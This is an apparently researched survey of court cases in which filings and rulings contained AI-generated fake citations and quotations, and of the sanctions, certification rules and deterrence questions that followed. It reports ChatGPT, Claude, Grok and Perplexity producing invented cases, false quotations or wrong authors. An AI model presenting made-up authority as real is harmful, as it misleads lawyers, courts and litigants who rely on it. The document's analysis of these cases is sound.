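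Sandeep Seth, a patent lawyer with more than thirty years' experience whose practice consisted of himself and a paralegal, wrote the response. After his first draft, he asked ChatGPT for case law "consistent with the facts of the case". After his second, he told it to write, as a judge, an order denying Overstock's motion, with case law holding that an inadvertent, immaterial mistake does not justify striking an expert's report. He thought this was his best chance of finding relevant cases. But he had specified the outcome in advance, much as Steven Schwartz had in his *Mata* prompts, and a convincing order with that outcome has to cite supporting precedents whether or not any exist.

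Judge Julie Robinson listed eleven problems in the brief. Seth traced four to the first query and four to the second, and did not account for the other three. *Hockett v. City of Topeka* was an invented case, and its docket number belonged to a Social Security appeal that Robinson had handled. The brief also quoted a real case, *Liquid Dynamics v. Vaughan*, as saying that courts should not exclude testimony simply because an expert had applied an incorrect claim construction. The quotation was false, and the appeals court had in fact upheld the exclusion of testimony for that reason.

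Four other lawyers' names were on the brief, and none of them checked a citation:

- Michael Doell, an associate at the firm Buether Joe, added exhibit numbers and corrected typing errors. Nobody expected him to question the work of a far more senior lawyer.
- Kenneth Kula, a senior lawyer at the same firm, was abroad on holiday and did not read it.
- Christopher Joe, the lead attorney, never looked at it.
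- David Cooper, the local lawyer in Kansas, received it on the day it was due. He read it all, but no citation "drew [his] attention", so he looked none of them up.

Cooper had caught an incomplete citation in an earlier draft, so he was reading with some care. But he was looking for citations that seemed wrong, and a language model's false citations have the correct form.

In *Mavy v. Commissioner of Social Security*, a supervising lawyer edited a brief that a contractor had drafted. She called the arguments "great" and pointed out weaknesses in the medical analysis. Her criticisms were about the substance of the argument, and the false citations stayed in the brief.

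In *Lexos*, only the opposing lawyers caught the false citations. Overstock's reply included a table of the fabricated and misleading citations. Eight days later, Lexos asked to file a corrected brief and admitted that Seth had used AI. Robinson learned of this only when she turned to the motions several months later, because the docket entries did not mention possible misconduct. She found that all five lawyers had violated Rule 11, fined four of them a total of $12,000, and gave Doell only a public admonishment.

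### Writers without licences: *LNU v. Blanche*

At the Sethi Law Group, an immigration firm in California, law graduates without licences wrote the legal arguments in briefs and chose the authorities. Mike Singh Sethi signed the briefs, and he and his colleague William Rounds told the Ninth Circuit that they "do not normally vet citations" when they review the writers' work. The firm required the writers to check their own citations, so the only people checking for mistakes were those most likely to have made them.

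Sethi's opening brief for three asylum seekers cited two invented cases, "Eduardo v. Garland" and "Lay v. Holder", and contained two false quotations. The government's lawyers did not mention these errors in their answer. Both sides then asked the court to decide the case without oral argument. The judges refused, and Rounds found the two invented cases while preparing to appear.

Sethi told the court that they were "typographical errors" and asked to replace them with real cases:

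| Cited in the brief | Offered as the intended case |
|---|---|
| "Eduardo v. Garland", 28 F.4th 742 (2022) | *Udo v. Garland*, 32 F.4th 1198 (2022) |
| "Lay v. Holder", 729 F.3d 962 (2013) | *Lai v. Holder*, 764 F.3d 1098 (2014) |

For these to be typing errors, someone would have had to get the name, volume and page wrong both times. The real cases did not support the points in the brief either. There is nothing about affidavits in *Lai*, so Sethi's motion also changed "affidavits" in the brief to "corroboration", but it left the false quotations unchanged. The judges concluded that the lawyers had searched for the closest real names to hide where the citations had come from.

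At the argument, Rounds said three times that nobody had used AI. A few minutes later, under further questioning, he conceded that AI use was "possible". In their written response, the two lawyers called it probable. They never identified a tool or a prompt, so the first steps that led to the false citations are unknown, and even the use of AI is an inference, although a strong one.

False citations may also spread when writers copy from earlier briefs, a route that most accounts overlook. "Eduardo v. Garland" appeared with the same volume and page in another of Sethi's briefs, for a different client. A model may have generated the citation twice, but a writer may well have copied it from one brief into the other. If so, an invented case was spreading through the firm's own files, and anyone who found it in an old brief would have been falsely reassured that it was real.

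The asylum seekers won their case anyway. The court fined each lawyer $2,500 and suspended both from practising before it for six months, mainly for what they said after the filing.

In *Matter of Mike Singh Sethi* (2026), the Board of Immigration Appeals imposed the same six-month suspension on Sethi's practice before the board, the immigration courts and the Department of Homeland Security. Sethi argued that there was a substantial dispute over whether he had knowingly misled the Ninth Circuit. The board rejected that argument and applied a regulation that presumes it should follow a federal court's suspension, so the second suspension does not independently confirm the facts behind the first.

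### Local counsel

A lawyer who is not admitted to a court can ask permission to appear there in a single case (pro hac vice). Courts usually require a local lawyer to join the case, partly so that someone who knows the court is responsible for the filings. In *Lifetime Well LLC v. IBSPOT.COM Inc* (2026), Judge Kearney of the Eastern District of Pennsylvania noted that local lawyers swear to make sure their out-of-town colleagues follow the rules.

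Local counsel often receive the brief too late to check it. In a Delaware case from November 2026 that closely resembles Cooper's, a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had violated conduct rules over a brief with AI-generated authorities, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two of them but none on the local lawyer, who said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for it. Cooper had also received his brief late and apologized, and he paid $1,000. A local lawyer could prevent the problem by refusing to sign anything that arrives too late to check. After the *Lexos* order to show cause, Cooper's firm began drafting a policy requiring its lawyers to verify every citation when they act as local counsel.

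In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a fee dispute between a lawyer and a Mississippi city, both sides cited nonexistent cases in briefs drafted by out-of-state lawyers, each working with a local lawyer, according to Reason's *Nonexistent Case Citations on Both Sides*. Judge Sharion Aycock wrote of "blindly relying on technology". She disqualified all four lawyers and imposed a two-year ban from her district on the pair from out of state, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*. The case shows a weakness in relying on opponents to catch errors, since lawyers who haven't read the cases they cite are unlikely to read the ones the other side cites.

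### Firms with rules

Several of these firms had rules against unapproved AI use. K&L Gates blocked the tools, Buether Joe prohibited using them to draft court papers, and Sethi and Rounds said their firm banned them but did not give the court a written copy of the policy. Sullivan & Cromwell acknowledged in an April 2026 letter in the Prince Global bankruptcy that its people had not followed its AI rules, after the opposing firm had found about 40 errors.

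A ban on AI fails when employees ignore it, as apparently happened at Sullivan & Cromwell and the Sethi firm, or when the false citation comes from someone outside the firm, as in *Lacey* and *Lexos*. A ban can also make people less watchful. Sethi and Rounds said they had not suspected AI because of their ban. The Buether Joe lawyers cited theirs as a reason not to sanction them, and Robinson answered that a prohibition without training, enforcement or verification would not prevent a recurrence. A rule that somebody must open every cited case, whoever wrote the draft, would have worked in all four firms if people had followed it.

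### A government lawyer and an expert witness

In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), in the Eastern District of North Carolina, Derence Fivehouse was challenging a change in the medication that the military's health program covers. Rudy Renfer, a Department of Justice lawyer with thirty years' experience, filed a brief opposing Fivehouse's request to add documents to the record. The brief cited page 296 of a decision that ends on page 295. Fivehouse found false quotations and misrepresented authorities in the brief and pointed them out in his reply.

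Renfer drafted the brief with AI, did not verify it and told his legal assistant to file it. Magistrate Judge Robert Numbers does not mention a colleague reviewing it before it was filed, so apparently Renfer alone was responsible for drafting, reviewing and signing it. The judge noted that the legal arguments were valid, which may have made the errors harder to notice, since a reader who knew the law would have found nothing odd in the brief's conclusions.

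In *Concord v. Anthropic*, a copyright suit by music publishers against the company that makes Claude, an expert declaration by an Anthropic data scientist contained a false reference to a statistics article rather than a legal authority. Ivana Dukanovic, one of Anthropic's lawyers at Latham & Watkins, explained the error to the court in May 2025. A colleague had found a real and relevant article through an ordinary web search, and Dukanovic had asked Claude to format the citation from a link. Claude returned the right journal, year and link but the wrong title and authors. The firm checked the citations manually and missed the error. The publishers' lawyers looked for an article with that title and author, found none and told the court. The magistrate judge struck the part of the declaration that relied on the article.

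The research here was sound, and the error entered during a step most people would consider clerical. Because the link worked, a checker who clicked on it would have reached a genuine article on the right subject and could easily have stopped there without comparing the title and the names.

### Errors that opponents or judges missed

Opposing lawyers can catch false citations quickly. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Leiske v. Kidd*, the defendants identified fictitious citations and fabricated quotations five days after the plaintiffs filed their brief. But the government's lawyers in *LNU* missed two invented cases, and some parties object only after others have found the errors. *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two Way Street* (Barago, 2026) describes a New York case in which two defendants pointed out nonexistent cases and a third supported sanctions only after the court had issued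 an order to show cause. The court denied the third defendant's request for legal fees because there was no evidence that its lawyers had spent "any particular amount of hours" on the fabricated citations.

If the opponent misses the error or has no chance to reply, only the court is left to catch it, as Wilner did in *Lacey*. The Tenth Circuit also found nonexistent cases in its own review of a brief in *Amarsingh v. Frontier Airlines*, and the filer admitted that ChatGPT had generated seven fabricated citations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors*.

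Judges' chambers have made the same mistakes. In July 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew orders after lawyers in the cases pointed out serious errors. Neals's ruling in a securities suit misquoted decisions and misstated their outcomes. Wingate's order, which temporarily blocked a state law on diversity programs, named people who were not parties to the case.

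Both judges explained what had happened in October 2025, in letters prompted by Senator Chuck Grassley, the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee. Neals wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research, against his chambers' policy. Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order. In both accounts, staff released an early draft before the usual review. If so, both chambers had a procedure for checking citations but nothing to stop a document from going out before the check was done.

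An error in a ruling is worse than one in a brief because the ruling takes effect. The lawyers who spotted these errors had to persuade a judge to withdraw his own order. In *H.C. v. Contreras* (2026), errors also got past the trial court, and it took an appeal to correct them. The California Court of Appeal reversed the judgment. In *Fivehouse*, Judge Numbers asked what would have happened if nobody had noticed the errors, since some judges cannot verify every citation and some clients cannot pay a lawyer to do it.

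### How far to trust the explanations

Almost everything known about the early steps comes from people who were facing a penalty, and their first accounts were often wrong. Sethi blamed typing errors. Renfer told the court that the error was "clerical in nature" and that he had accidentally filed an unfinished draft. Wingate also called the mistakes in his order clerical before he disclosed the use of AI. Vahedy's email in *Lacey* did not mention AI, but he swore that he had not known it was used. Copeland, who supplied the replacement citations, did know. Seth's case is the main exception, because Lexos disclosed his use of ChatGPT in its first filing about the errors.

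Renfer's story changed again at the hearing. He first read out a statement that did not mention AI. He gave a fuller account only after Numbers took him through the false quotations one by one, testifying that he had accidentally saved another document over his draft on December 22, had "panicked", and had used AI to catch up. Numbers checked this against the court's calendar. Renfer had filed the brief on December 23, a week before it was due, and the judge found his story not credible.

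Accounts are most reliable where a document can confirm them. Wilner obtained the outline Copeland had sent. Seth claimed that humans had written about 95% of his brief, and Robinson tested this by comparing the original with the corrected version. She found that ChatGPT had supplied every citation except the generic ones on the standard for expert testimony. However, she cites only Seth's declaration for the prompts, not a chat log. Courts could learn much more about how these errors begin if they ordered filers to produce their saved chats.

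Admissions deserve more weight than excuses because they usually hurt the speaker, but they can also serve the speaker's interests. The Ninth Circuit said that Sethi and Rounds might have received a lighter penalty if they had disclosed promptly, so lawyers now have a reason to confess early and fully. Some also have a reason to protect others. Seth asked Robinson to sanction only him, and Copeland wrote that the problem "began with me—full stop". Others blamed subordinates, such as unlicensed writers, an intern or a clerk, and in those cases the supervisor's version is the one on record.

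Claims about a person's state of mind are the hardest to assess. Seth swore that this was the only time he had used ChatGPT and that he had meant to check the results. Nothing in the order confirms or refutes either statement. Judges' findings about state of mind also need careful reading. Judge Numbers held that Renfer had "knowingly and intentionally" submitted false material, partly because he had deliberately used AI and deliberately filed the result, when anyone could foresee that such tools invent authority. That reasoning may well justify a sanction, but it does not establish that Renfer knew any given quotation was false. The difference matters to someone designing a tool or a checking procedure, because a warning might help a careless user but would do little to stop a dishonest one.

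### Which checks failed

The most common failure was that nobody was assigned to look up the cited cases. Reviewers read for style, strategy or typing errors, and signers relied on colleagues they respected. The first correction was also often too narrow. Copeland and his colleagues fixed only the two citations that Wilner had named, and Sethi left his false quotations in place.

In the table, the opposing side notices the error more often than anyone else, but the table includes only errors that somebody noticed.

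| Incident | Drafting | Review and signature | After filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Lacey* | Copeland sent AI research unchecked and did not disclose its origin | Vahedy checked only his own cases; everyone assumed someone else had done the rest | No replies allowed; the special master noticed |
| *Lexos* | Seth did not check ChatGPT's citations | Two lawyers did not read the brief; two read it without checking citations | Overstock noticed; the judge learned of it months later |
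| *LNU* | Unlicensed writers had to check their own work | The lawyers did not vet citations | The government missed the errors; Rounds found two before oral argument |
| Delaware, November 2026 | Nobody verified AI-generated authorities | Local counsel got the brief at the last minute | The court noticed |
| Prince Global | Staff did not follow the firm's AI rules | About 40 errors remained at filing | The opposing firm noticed |
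| *Withers* | Out-of-state lawyers on both sides relied on AI | Local counsel on both sides approved the briefs | The judge removed all four lawyers |
| *Fivehouse* | Renfer did not verify an AI draft | No second reader on record | The plaintiff noticed |
| *Concord* | A lawyer did not compare Claude's formatted citation with the article | A manual citation check missed the wrong title and authors | The publishers noticed |
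| Judge Neals | An intern used ChatGPT against chambers policy | Staff released the draft before the citation check | A party's lawyers noticed after the ruling |
| Judge Wingate | A clerk drafted with Perplexity | Staff released the draft before review | The state's lawyers noticed after the ruling |

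## How courts set penalties, and whether penalties and new rules deter

Before penalizing someone for filing a false citation, a judge must give the filer notice and a chance to answer. The judge then chooses which legal power to use, decides whether the filer was careless or dishonest, considers how the filer behaved once caught, and sets a penalty. In February 2026, one federal court followed these steps and fined a lawyer $2,500, while another entered judgment against a lawyer's client.

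### Notice and questions

The process usually starts with an order to show cause. In *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, a trademark case in Manhattan, Judge Failla explained that due process requires the judge to tell the lawyer what he appears to have done wrong and which legal power she may use to sanction him.

Such an order can also help the court find out how the errors happened. In *Whiting v. City of Athens*, three judges of the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, found more than two dozen fake citations and misstatements of fact in briefs from the lawyers Van Irion and Russ Egli (Bush, 2026). The judges told them to file a copy of every authority they had cited, highlight the quoted passages, say who had written the briefs and whether generative AI had helped, and explain how they had checked the citations.

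Irion and Egli refused to answer the questions. Among other objections, they invoked the privileges that keep a lawyer's advice and working papers confidential. Bush replied that those privileges don't cover how someone checks citations. According to the Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog, this ruling may encourage trial judges to order similar disclosures. Such disclosures would give researchers better evidence than lawyers' excuses. But because Irion and Egli never answered, nobody has established that AI wrote the false citations in *Whiting*.

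### Legal powers and state of mind

Federal judges have several powers to choose from, and each requires a different degree of fault.

| Power | Fault required | What the court can order |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 11 (trial courts) | An unreasonable inquiry; in the Second Circuit, bad faith if the judge acts alone | Whatever is enough to deter a repeat |
| Section 1927 of the federal judicial code | Prolonging a case "unreasonably and vexatiously" | Payment of the opponent's extra fees and costs |
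| Appellate Rule 38 | None beyond a frivolous appeal, even an inadvertent one | Payment of the opponent's fees, and single or double costs |
| Appellate Rule 46(c) | Conduct unbecoming a lawyer, or breach of a court rule | Professional discipline, including a fine |
| Inherent power | Usually bad faith | Fines, fees, removal from the case, suspension or loss of the case |

Bush used Rule 38 to make Irion and Egli pay the other side's legal fees and twice its costs. Rule 38 does not allow fines, so he used the court's inherent power to fine them $15,000 each.

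That step required bad faith, which in the Sixth Circuit means that the case lacked merit at least in part, the lawyer knew or had reason to know this, and the lawyer had an improper motive. Bush found the motive in the lawyers' attempt to force a result that the law did not allow. This reasoning is not entirely convincing, since he also wrote that some legitimate case law might have supported the appeal. The lawyers' refusal to explain themselves is stronger evidence of bad faith.

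Carelessness has become harder to distinguish from bad faith since *Mata*, where Castel relied on Schwartz having searched for a case and failed to find it. In *Flycatcher*, Failla found that the lawyer, Steven Feldman, either knew or was aware of a high probability that his use of AI would produce false citations. She applied this finding even to his first brief, which he wrote before anyone had warned him. By that reasoning, almost any lawyer who files unchecked AI text today could be acting in bad faith, because the risk is so well known.

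A Connecticut federal judge likewise found "subjective bad faith" in a lawyer who had expressed remorse and promised to change how he verified his work, and fined him $3,500, according to Law360's *Conn. Atty To Fork Over $3,500 For AI Errors*. Wide use of this reasoning makes penalties easier to impose, but it also makes findings of bad faith less informative, since they no longer distinguish a lawyer who didn't check the citations from one who suspected they were false.

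Some judges don't think publicity is enough warning. The New York State Bar Association's survey of recent decisions, *Beyond the Mirage* (2026), describes *McCarthy v. Drug Enforcement Administration*, in which the Third Circuit only reprimanded a lawyer whose briefs contained erroneous citations and misleading summaries of earlier agency decisions. The majority chose the light penalty because the court had never warned its lawyers about unverified AI research, but a dissenting judge thought they needed no such warning.

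### *Fletcher v. Experian*

Heather Hersh's false quotations appeared in an appeal over earlier sanctions. A Texas trial court had ordered her colleague Shawn Jaffer and his firm to pay two companies about $33,000 for bringing an identity-theft suit without investigating it properly. Hersh was the only lawyer who signed the reply brief.

On December 18, 2025, the Fifth Circuit ordered her to show cause and listed 16 fabricated quotations and five other misstatements. Four of the quotations were attributed to *Fox v. Vice*, a real Supreme Court decision about legal fees, and another to an opponent, the lender Bridgecrest. The brief also stated that nobody had served a formal Rule 11 motion, although Bridgecrest had served one at least 21 days before filing it. Checking the cited cases would not have caught these last two errors, because they concerned the case's own record, not legal authority.

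Some of the fabrication was also unnecessary. One false quotation said that due process requires notice and a hearing before sanctions. Real decisions say much the same, and Failla cites one of them in *Flycatcher*.

Hersh's explanation changed as the court pressed her. She first wrote that she had "relied on publicly available versions of the cases" and did not mention AI. The judges did not believe this and sent her more questions. She then named six sources. One was Google Scholar, which has no case summaries that could have supplied a false quotation. Three others, CourtListener, Justia and FindLaw, do have summaries, but the court read those for every case in her brief and found none of the false text. The remaining two, Casetext and vLex, are generative AI products, which does not fit well with her description of "free online case repositories".

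When the court asked Hersh directly about AI, she admitted using it but said she had done so only to organize her arguments and break up long paragraphs. The judges did not believe this explanation either. She described no steps to verify the brief, so Elrod concluded that she had taken none. The court also thought she had probably used AI to write her answer to the show-cause order.

Elrod relied on Rule 46(c) and the court's inherent power. Fifth Circuit precedent allows a simple admonition when the misconduct was an unintentional first offence and the lawyer has already apologized. These factors did not help Hersh. In June 2025 a magistrate judge in another case had found that she acted recklessly. He did not fine her, because he trusted that she had learned the importance of diligence and candour, but he warned that similar conduct would probably cost her money next time.

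The Fifth Circuit fined Hersh $2,500 and said it would probably have imposed less if she had accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming. It did not say how much less, so it is unclear how much of the fine was for failing to check and how much was for the evasive answers. The court had already thrown out the $33,000 order against Jaffer and his firm, so Hersh's side won the appeal in which she misquoted the law.

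### What makes a penalty heavier

The size of the penalty has little to do with the number of errors. Hersh paid $2,500 for 21 errors. A New York appeals court ordered the lawyer in *Deutsche Bank v. LeTennier* to pay $5,000 for papers that contained 23 fake citations, many of them filed after the other side had pointed out the problem. A federal court in Ohio imposed a $7,500 penalty for four invented cases and misrepresentations of seven others.

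Judge Bush justified the $15,000 fines in *Whiting* on the grounds that the misconduct covered three appeals and that smaller fines "have plainly been inadequate". He then listed four aggravating facts. Irion and Egli were already appealing sanctions when they filed the briefs. Courts had already disciplined both for lack of candour, and a trial court suspended Irion for five years for lying to it while he was still briefing the appeals. Both lawyers defied the order to show cause. Instead of apologizing, as most lawyers in their position do, they accused the court of conspiring to harass them.

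None of these facts concerns how the false citations got into the briefs. The same is largely true of Hersh's case and the suspensions in *LNU v. Blanche*. A lawyer's conduct after the filing has a large influence on the penalty, and judges have much better evidence about it because they see it for themselves.

### From a reprimand to loss of the case

A reprimand like the one in *McCarthy* costs a lawyer no money. Most fines are small compared with what an opponent can spend answering a bad brief, so an order to pay those legal fees can be much larger. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a family's dispute over an Oregon winery, the court ordered the plaintiffs' lawyers to pay about $95,000 in defence fees. The local lawyer owed 15% of this, and the out-of-state lawyer owed the other 85% plus a separate $15,500, for a total of about $110,000 between them. Most of that money compensated the defendants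 for their expenses, so a lawyer who files equally false citations in a small case could owe far less.

A court can also disqualify lawyers, removing them from the case. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), Judge Anna Manasco of the federal court in northern Alabama disqualified three lawyers who were defending a former state prison commissioner. She reasoned that if fines and public embarrassment deterred lawyers, there would not be so many earlier cases to cite.

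In *Billups v. Louisville Municipal School District*, a Mississippi age-discrimination suit, the court disqualified three lawyers and ordered their firm to audit its own work and report the results. According to NYSBA, a junior lawyer had used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to draft at least ten filings with false citations or holdings, violating a policy the firm had adopted after discovering the problem. She and her two supervisors had attended a course on the ethics of AI. The three also had to send the sanctions order to the judge in each of their pending cases. Unlike a fine, an audit can uncover errors that no opponent noticed, and sending the order gives other judges a reason to check the lawyers' citations.

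Feldman's client, Affable Avenue, lost its case. It was one of about twenty defendants in the *Flycatcher* suit. In June 2025 Feldman filed a brief in which, by his own count, 14 of 60 cited cases were fake. Joel MacMull, a lawyer for another defendant, emailed him a list of the errors and asked him to tell the court. Feldman instead asked MacMull to check a replacement brief.

He answered the order to show cause with a letter about the scribes of ancient Assyria. The letter attributed to *Mata* a sentence that came from a law firm's website. Shortly before the hearing, he submitted another brief that cited another invented case. He testified under oath that he had run the first brief through AI programs three times and had never checked its citations himself. He said he had no time to go to the bar association library, where he could use Westlaw and Lexis.

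Before ending a case as a punishment, courts in the Second Circuit consider five things: bad faith, harm to the other side, a pattern of misconduct, whether the lawyer corrected it, and whether it is likely to happen again. Failla found that all five counted against Feldman. She struck Affable's filings and entered a default judgment, so Affable lost without a trial. She also allowed MacMull to claim his legal fees from Feldman.

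### Should the client pay?

Failla relied on an old rule that a lawyer's acts bind the client, and did not find that Affable itself had done anything wrong. Bush could have applied the same rule in *Whiting* but chose not to sanction the client because there was no evidence that the client had taken part. The Supreme Court of Alabama divided over a similar question in *Ibach v. Stewart* (2026). The majority dismissed an appeal because of extensive hallucinations, and other justices thought the penalties were too harsh.

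The best argument for Failla's approach is that lesser steps had failed. Feldman had already ignored an opponent's warning, an order to show cause and an explicit threat of default. But Failla could have fined him or removed him from the case, and either would have hurt him more directly. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* suggests that Affable can presumably now sue him for malpractice.

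That remedy depends on the lawyer's ability to pay. On November 24, 2026, the Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended Arleesha Wilson, the Cleveland lawyer penalized $7,500. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that she owed more than $647,000 in court judgments, including $625,000 to former clients who had won a malpractice case over a roofing dispute. By her disciplinary hearing in March 2026, she had paid none of the court-ordered penalties.

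The disciplinary complaint against Wilson covered five client matters, including the roofing case, so her suspension was not a penalty for false citations alone. She was also unusually evasive in the roofing case. When the federal court asked for copies of the four cases, she sent 1,395 pages of other decisions. At the hearing, she offered three substitutes before admitting that she had used AI and could not find the originals.

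### Self-represented litigants

When people without a law licence represent themselves, courts can only warn them, order them to pay money, or act against the filing or the case. There is no licence to suspend, and a court can hardly disqualify people from presenting their own cases. Judges often begin with a warning. In *Al-Hamim v. Star Hearthstone* (2024), the Colorado Court of Appeals did not penalize a self-represented litigant who had apologized for citing fake cases, but said it might do so in future.

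A federal court in Mississippi ordered a self-represented plaintiff in *Ferris v. Amazon.com Services* to pay Amazon's costs of responding to his fabricated citations. In *Matter of Julien v. Arthur* (2026), a child custody case, a New York appeals court held that unverified AI use in an appeal brief can justify a sanction even when the litigant has no lawyer.

Searching for an invented case takes the opponent just as long when a self-represented litigant cites it as when a lawyer does. But a self-represented litigant may never have heard that AI tools can invent cases, may lack access to a commercial database and may not know how to read a citation. A court that imposes a fine assumes that the person could have done better. For many of these litigants, clear instructions before they file would probably prevent more errors than a penalty afterwards.

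### England

The leading English decision is *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), in which the High Court dealt with two cases together. In one, a barrister had cited five nonexistent cases in a housing claim. In the other, 18 of 45 citations did not exist, and the solicitor had relied on research done by his client.

The court said its possible responses include public criticism, costs orders, referral to a professional regulator, contempt proceedings and, in the worst cases, referral to the police. Contempt can lead to prison, but it requires more than negligence. The judges thought the barrister's conduct met the threshold for contempt proceedings but decided not to start them against her, and warned other lawyers not to treat this leniency as a precedent. They referred both lawyers to their regulators. As in the United States, the factors they listed included whether the lawyer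 had given an immediate and truthful explanation.

In England, professional discipline can end a lawyer's career. *UK tribunal bans foreign lawyer over AI-generated false case citations* (Dino, 2026) describes the case of Abishek Kumar, who faced discipline after being convicted of employing someone without the right to work. His written defence contained false AI-generated citations. After the regulator pointed them out and referred him to an earlier High Court ruling on the subject, he used AI again to draft an email explaining what had happened, which contained further errors. The tribunal removed him from the register of foreign lawyers and said that either the conviction or the citations would have been enough to justify removal.

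### New rules

Several American courts and professional bodies have responded with rules about AI or checking citations. The rules differ in what filers must promise.

| Court or body | Requirement | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth Circuit | Certify that no generative AI was used, or that a human checked its text | Drafted, then declined |
| Tenth Circuit | Certify that a human verified all cited authorities and quotations | Adopted in November; takes effect at the start of 2027 |
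| Florida | By signing, confirm that the authorities exist and are accurately cited | Adopted in late May 2026 |
| Connecticut state courts | Independently verify citations, authorities and evidence produced by AI | Issued in June 2026 |
| New York state courts | Model rule: review the filing carefully and make sure it contains nothing fictitious | In force since June 1; each judge decides whether to use the model rule |
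| California courts | Courts must adopt policies on generative AI that address hallucinated output | In force |
| State Bar of California | Lawyers must verify that authorities exist and are accurate | Proposed as of October |
| Texas | By signing, represent that citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated | Proposed as of October |

The details of the California and Texas measures come from Demir, and the wording of the Florida rule comes from UNC Law Library. The Connecticut rule applies to both lawyers and self-represented litigants, and violating it can bring penalties that end a case, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*.

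The Tenth Circuit is the first federal appeals court to adopt such a rule. Its clerk, Chris Wolpert, conceded that lawyers already had to check their filings but said the court kept seeing AI-assisted filings that they had not checked, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, citing Reuters (*У США юристів можуть зобов’язати перевіряти всі судові документи*, 2026). From January, the court can strike a filing, treat the affected argument as abandoned, or dismiss the appeal, as well as impose fines and fees (Henderson, *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*, 2026).

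Opponents of AI-specific rules, including many who commented on the Fifth Circuit's draft, argue that existing rules already demand accuracy. A lawyer who signs a brief without reading it can just as easily sign a certificate the same way. *Lacey v. State Farm* illustrates another weakness of rules that apply only to AI-assisted filings. The lawyers at K&L Gates did not know that their colleague's outline came from AI. Under the Fifth Circuit's draft, they could have certified in good faith that nobody had used AI, and the false citations would still have reached the court.

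Supporters of new rules can point to *McCarthy*, where the majority thought the lack of a warning was a reason for leniency. A published rule provides that warning. It also gives a reminder at filing to self-represented litigants, who are unlikely to read opinions about other people's sanctions. It is easier to prove that a certificate is false than that an inquiry was unreasonable. A judge who can disregard a single argument also has a moderate penalty that fits the error.

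Florida's approach avoids the problem in *Lacey* because the lawyer's promise concerns the authorities, not the software. The State Bar of Wisconsin's *Ethics Watch* describes the lawyer's signature as a representation that the lawyer has verified the legal authorities, including any that AI produced. Rules that require only that a case exist and be cited correctly may do little about misrepresented authority, because a lawyer could confirm a case's name and number without knowing whether the court said what the brief claims. The Texas proposal expressly covers holdings.

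The adopted rules are all too new for anyone to have measured their effect. Researchers could do this fairly well in the Tenth Circuit by sampling briefs at random from before and after January 2027 and comparing the change in fabricated citations with the change in a neighbouring circuit. Counts of sanctions would be misleading, because a new rule may also lead judges to check citations more closely and write more decisions.

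### Do penalties deter?

Bush treated the "continuous stream" of new cases as proof that smaller fines had failed, and Manasco reasoned similarly. This inference is weak because AI use has grown at the same time. If fines persuaded half of all careless lawyers to check but three times as many lawyers used AI, bad filings would still rise by 50%.

On a rough comparison, recorded cases per AI-assisted filing may have stayed about level from 2025 to 2026. Charlotin's database has about 1,270 decisions from the first three quarters of 2026, or about 1,700 a year. It has roughly 940 from all earlier years combined, so the yearly rate in 2026 was at least 1.8 times that of 2025. In Shah and Levy's sample, the share of federal complaints with AI-written text in early 2026 was about 1.7 times the 2025 share.

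The quarterly counts fell during 2026 while AI use probably kept growing, which suggests that the rate improved, although the latest quarters are incomplete. Henderson reports that Charlotin attributes the decline to both awareness of hallucinations and better models. If awareness did help, well-publicized sanctions probably contributed, but nobody has separated their effect from that of better software.

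Sanctions also take time to have any effect. Feldman filed his first false brief in June 2025, and Failla ruled in February 2026. A heavy penalty announced in the spring of 2026 could not have influenced most of the filings that courts were ruling on that summer.

Repeat offenders are more direct evidence against deterrence. Feldman, Kumar and the lawyer in *LeTennier* all filed more false citations after someone had pointed out the first ones, and Hersh had avoided a fine only months before her reply brief. In the Mississippi case, neither a training course nor a new firm policy stopped the junior lawyer. These cases show that warnings can fail but give little indication of how often, because a lawyer who checks every citation after a warning doesn't appear in the record again. Pfefferkorn found only a handful of lawyers in more than one case, and one of them had four cases so close together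 that a penalty had little time to change the lawyer's behavior.

The likelihood of a penalty may matter more than its size. Suppose a lawyer can save $1,000 of time by not checking a brief. A $3,000 fine outweighs that saving only if skipping the check leads to a fine more than one time in three. The risk for most unchecked briefs is probably far smaller, since many contain no error and some errors go unnoticed. Publicity and career damage make being caught worse than the fine alone. The government lawyer in *Fivehouse* resigned or was fired, according to NYSBA. But a larger fine will do little to deter lawyers who don't expect to be caught or who believe the tool is reliable.

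### Checking or confessing

Reducing penalties for candour could weaken deterrence further. If a prompt confession cuts the $3,000 fine to $1,500, skipping the check saves money unless more than two in three unchecked filings lead to a fine. Lawyers may conclude that the safest plan is to file without checking and apologize quickly if someone complains.

Candour still helps a court. A lawyer who withdraws a false citation the same day saves the opponent hours of searching and may keep the citation out of a ruling. In *Lexos*, *LNU* and *Flycatcher*, incomplete or false explanations made extra work for everyone. A lower penalty for confessing encourages lawyers to limit the damage, even if it does nothing to stop them from filing false citations in the first place.

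The discount for confession is hard to see across courts. The New Mexico Supreme Court fined a defence lawyer $5,000 after he admitted using an AI-tainted brief in a murder appeal, according to Law360's *New Mexico Atty Hit With $5K Fine For Bot-Tainted Brief*. In *United States v. Farris*, the Sixth Circuit removed a court-appointed lawyer from a criminal appeal and denied him payment after he admitted using AI to draft the briefs, as the State Bar of Michigan (2026) reports. The remorseful lawyer in Connecticut paid $3,500. Hersh, who misled the Fifth Circuit, paid less than any of them. These four decisions don't show that confession reliably lowers the penalty, but the cases differ in many ways, so they don't prove that it is useless either.

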